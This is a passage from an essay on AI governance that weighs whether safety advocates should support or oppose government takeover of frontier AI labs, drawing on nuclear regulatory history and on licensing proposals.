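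Other readers thought the government could take control without anything like a Manhattan Project. Officials might offer a lab help with network security in exchange for a say in its decisions. That resembles the outcome the Cairo Review considers most likely, in which labs become something like defense contractors, with private owners, security clearances and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis.

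The inevitability arguments therefore give good reason to expect heavy government involvement, but little reason to expect a single state project. Advocates probably can't keep officials out of the labs, but they have a better chance of influencing how many decisions about training, release, access and safety those officials take over.

### What advocates can change

Safety advocates may already be making consolidation more likely without meaning to. The Cairo Review argues that when Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous for general release, it conceded the main premise behind state control, which is that some AI capabilities are too consequential to treat as ordinary products. Ackerman used an Anthropic researcher's estimate of extinction risk to argue for nationalization. Tabarrok says people who argue for fearing AI lend support to many responses they never asked for. He compares them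 to the environmentalists who won the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. In his view, the government has since used the powers they won for its own purposes.

If he is right, an advocate who warns of catastrophe without saying who should control AI is not neutral. Advocates can make a takeover less likely with little effort by naming a preferred remedy, such as a licensing law, and doing so is unlikely to offend officials much.

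Advocates may get few chances to oppose consolidation by testifying against a bill. The Cairo Review expects soft nationalization to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. In June 2026, Anthropic's newest models went offline nine hours after the government's first demand. A campaign that starts during an episode like that will be too late, so advocates would have to persuade Congress beforehand to limit what officials may demand in an emergency, and for how long.

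Advocates can also lose allies by opposing consolidation. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* (2026) argues that the safety movement underrates the organized left as a partner in slowing frontier development. Some people on the left find nationalization appealing, and Ackerman says he wrote his first column hoping to expand the left's ambitions to expropriate the labs. A loud campaign against public ownership could drive these people away from a licensing law they might otherwise support.

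This second harm matters even if the labs stay private. In the example, suppose losing allies makes the private race 0.1 points more dangerous. The race continues in 70% of cases, so the average harm is 0.07 points. That leaves only 0.03 points of the campaign's 0.1-point gain to offset the harm from lost influence over a state project, so the break-even figure falls from 0.33 points to 0.1.

### The case for government control as the least bad option

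The alignment researcher Seth Herd made a tentative case for government control in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025). His main worry is proliferation, because each additional group with its own AGI adds to the risk that someone will deploy one recklessly or use it to attack others. An AGI that can improve itself might design new weapons in secret, giving an advantage to whoever strikes first, so one fanatic could be enough to cause a disaster. Governments have both the power and a self-interested reason to keep the number of such groups small.

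Herd adds that governments are usually more patient than companies. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were enemies, and thinks the United States and China could do the same with AGI.

He takes seriously the risks that government control could put enormous power in dangerous hands, and that a race between hostile states could end in a misaligned AGI or an accidental nuclear war. But he thinks government control "may be the best of a bad set of options", because he hadn't heard of another realistic way to limit dangerous AGI. If a government takeover is largely inevitable, he would rather it came early, while governments can still stop the technology from spreading.

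If Herd's argument is right, consolidation has a larger benefit in the example. If having fewer developers removed another 4 points of risk, the project's benefits would rise from 3 points to 7. With 8 points of other harms, it would be only 1 point worse than the race.

But Herd's argument is mostly about how many groups can build AGI, and a government can limit that number without running a lab. He dismisses nationalization as too clumsy to be realistic. He imagines officials visiting the labs, asking politely to follow their progress, and taking partial or full control later if they think they need to. A licensing law could also limit the number of developers, and it would leave a public record.

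There are also more alternatives now than when Herd wrote in March 2025, including the three regulatory bills in Congress and the AI Futures Project's Plan A. None is in force, so his pessimism may still be justified. His claim about patience fits poorly with Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for military AI.

Herd distinguishes convincing officials that AGI will be powerful from convincing them that it could escape human control. Officials who believed only the first claim would have a reason to take over the labs but no reason to slow them down.

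### Three positions an advocate could take

Thierer opposes every form of nationalization, and a safety advocate could do the same for different reasons. The position is easy to explain, and officials can't bargain it away piece by piece, which is useful when government control may grow through many small steps. But it would be the wrong position in some foreseeable situations. If a lab's AI began improving itself and the lab refused a lawful order to stop, few safety advocates would want the government to leave the lab alone.

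Opposition is also harder to justify when a lab goes bankrupt. Schneier and Nathan Sanders have a stronger argument for nationalizing labs that investors abandon, because a bankrupt lab can't simply keep competing as a private company. A court might have to sell its chips and weights to the highest bidder, who could be a less careful competitor.

An advocate could instead oppose consolidation by default and state the exceptions in advance. Ball's position is close to this. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of a March interview, he wants the government to supervise frontier labs roughly as it supervises banks. He rejects state ownership because he thinks it would damage international trust and eventually lead to tyranny, but he would let the government use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to computing power in an emergency.

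Officials could also handle an insolvent lab much as they handle a failed bank. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually takes control, protects insured deposits, and sells the bank or winds it up. If a lab failed, officials could secure its weights and stop its training runs, then transfer or close the lab by a fixed date.

An exception for "national security" would be too broad, because officials could invoke it whenever they liked. A narrower exception would name the triggering event, require someone outside the executive branch to confirm that it had happened, and end government control on a specific date. Even then, advocates would be relying on officials to give up the world's best AI on schedule.

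Forethought recommends a third approach, which is to improve both possible arrangements without pushing for either. Davidson and Hadshar care more about design than about the number of projects, so they favor work that would help under either arrangement, such as better security and ways to prevent secret loyalties. They warn readers against being very confident that centralizing would be good.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* addresses the state's side of the problem. It proposes seven safety features based on interviews with experts, and warns that a careless project could do more damage to national security than the status quo. It also points out that a government project could buy so much computing power that nobody else could do a frontier training run. That would amount to a ban on private competitors, and advocates watching only for a nationalization bill might miss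 it.

The invented example shows the appeal of Forethought's approach. Suppose a safeguard would reduce risk by 0.5 points under either arrangement. If advocates had only a 20% chance of getting it adopted, pushing for it would reduce risk by 0.1 points on average, as much as the campaign against consolidation, and they would make fewer enemies.

But "improve either" doesn't much help an advocate when a senator asks for their position on a specific bill. Good safeguards can also make it easier to win support for a takeover, and a court or a later president may then remove them. The Supreme Court has already removed the kind of job protection that Senator Sanders wrote into his bill.

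An advocate could combine the two more flexible positions by spending most of their time on safeguards that help with or without a takeover, while still opposing any takeover that lacks them. Default opponents differ from Forethought in expecting supporters of a takeover to prove that it would be safer, partly because the government can take over a private lab later but may never give up a state project. This argument is weaker if waiting could also have irreversible results, such as a lab becoming too powerful to control or dangerous weights spreading around the world.

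### Regulating labs without running them

An advocate who wants the government to regulate frontier labs but not run them may seem inconsistent, because this means trusting officials to decide when a company must stop a training run but not to conduct one themselves.

A regulator that also runs the lab has to judge its own work. Every failed test would count against its own project, and every delay would put its deadlines at risk. An outside regulator can stop a company without admitting a mistake of its own, and the company can challenge the order in court. An advocate can therefore support private development and public control of its dangers without believing that officials are wiser or more honest as regulators than as lab managers.

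A 1954 US law told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the nuclear power industry and to regulate its safety. According to *Our History*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), critics in the 1960s called the rules on radiation and reactor safety too weak. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. Congress abolished the old commission and created the NRC, which began work in January 1975. A state AI project would create a stronger conflict of interest than the old commission had, because officials would be regulating systems they had built themselves, whereas the commission promoted other people's reactors.

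Separation didn't prevent accidents. In 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But the NRC could then demand better operator training and emergency planning from the industry without having to defend reactors of its own.

Congress did not give the NRC control over the weapons plants and most government nuclear laboratories, which eventually passed to the Energy Department. GAO's *External Regulation Savings in Safety and Health Activities at DOE Science Laboratories* (2003) calls the department unusual among federal agencies because it regulates and inspects its own facilities. In the early 1990s, the department's leaders promised to let outsiders regulate worker safety and to phase out self-regulation over ten years. Five years later, the department's position was unclear, according to GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker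 and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998).

In 2008 GAO was still asking the department to strengthen its internal safety office, because the offices running nuclear programs had a conflict of interest in overseeing their own work. The department disagreed with the findings but accepted three of the five recommendations. Outside oversight has also faced problems. Even after Congress strengthened the nuclear safety board's right to information, Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reported continuing concerns that the department's revised order would hinder the board's work.

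This is a general difficulty in government. *Can the government regulate itself?*, a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, argues that even efficient and responsive agencies may struggle to change one another's behavior. Researchers have found that public power plants and water utilities break environmental rules more often than private ones, which fits this account. But David Konisky, one of the researchers, said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatization could bring its own problems, including a loss of accountability, and that stronger incentives for public agencies might also work.

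The Navy's reactor program, which largely regulates itself, is the best counterexample. But self-regulation is a poor default for a new AI project, which would have to develop the Navy program's expertise and patience while under pressure to move fast.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest one form of binding regulation without state ownership, in which rules apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. Such rules could cover how a lab trains a model and uses it internally as well as what it sells, which would answer one of the better arguments for a state project.

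Safety advocates can consistently support strong regulation and oppose consolidation only if officials can't use their discretion over licenses to gradually take over labs. A licensing law would therefore need published tests, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. In an emergency, officials might need to stop a model before meeting all these requirements, so the law would also have to allow temporary orders that expire unless a court extends them.
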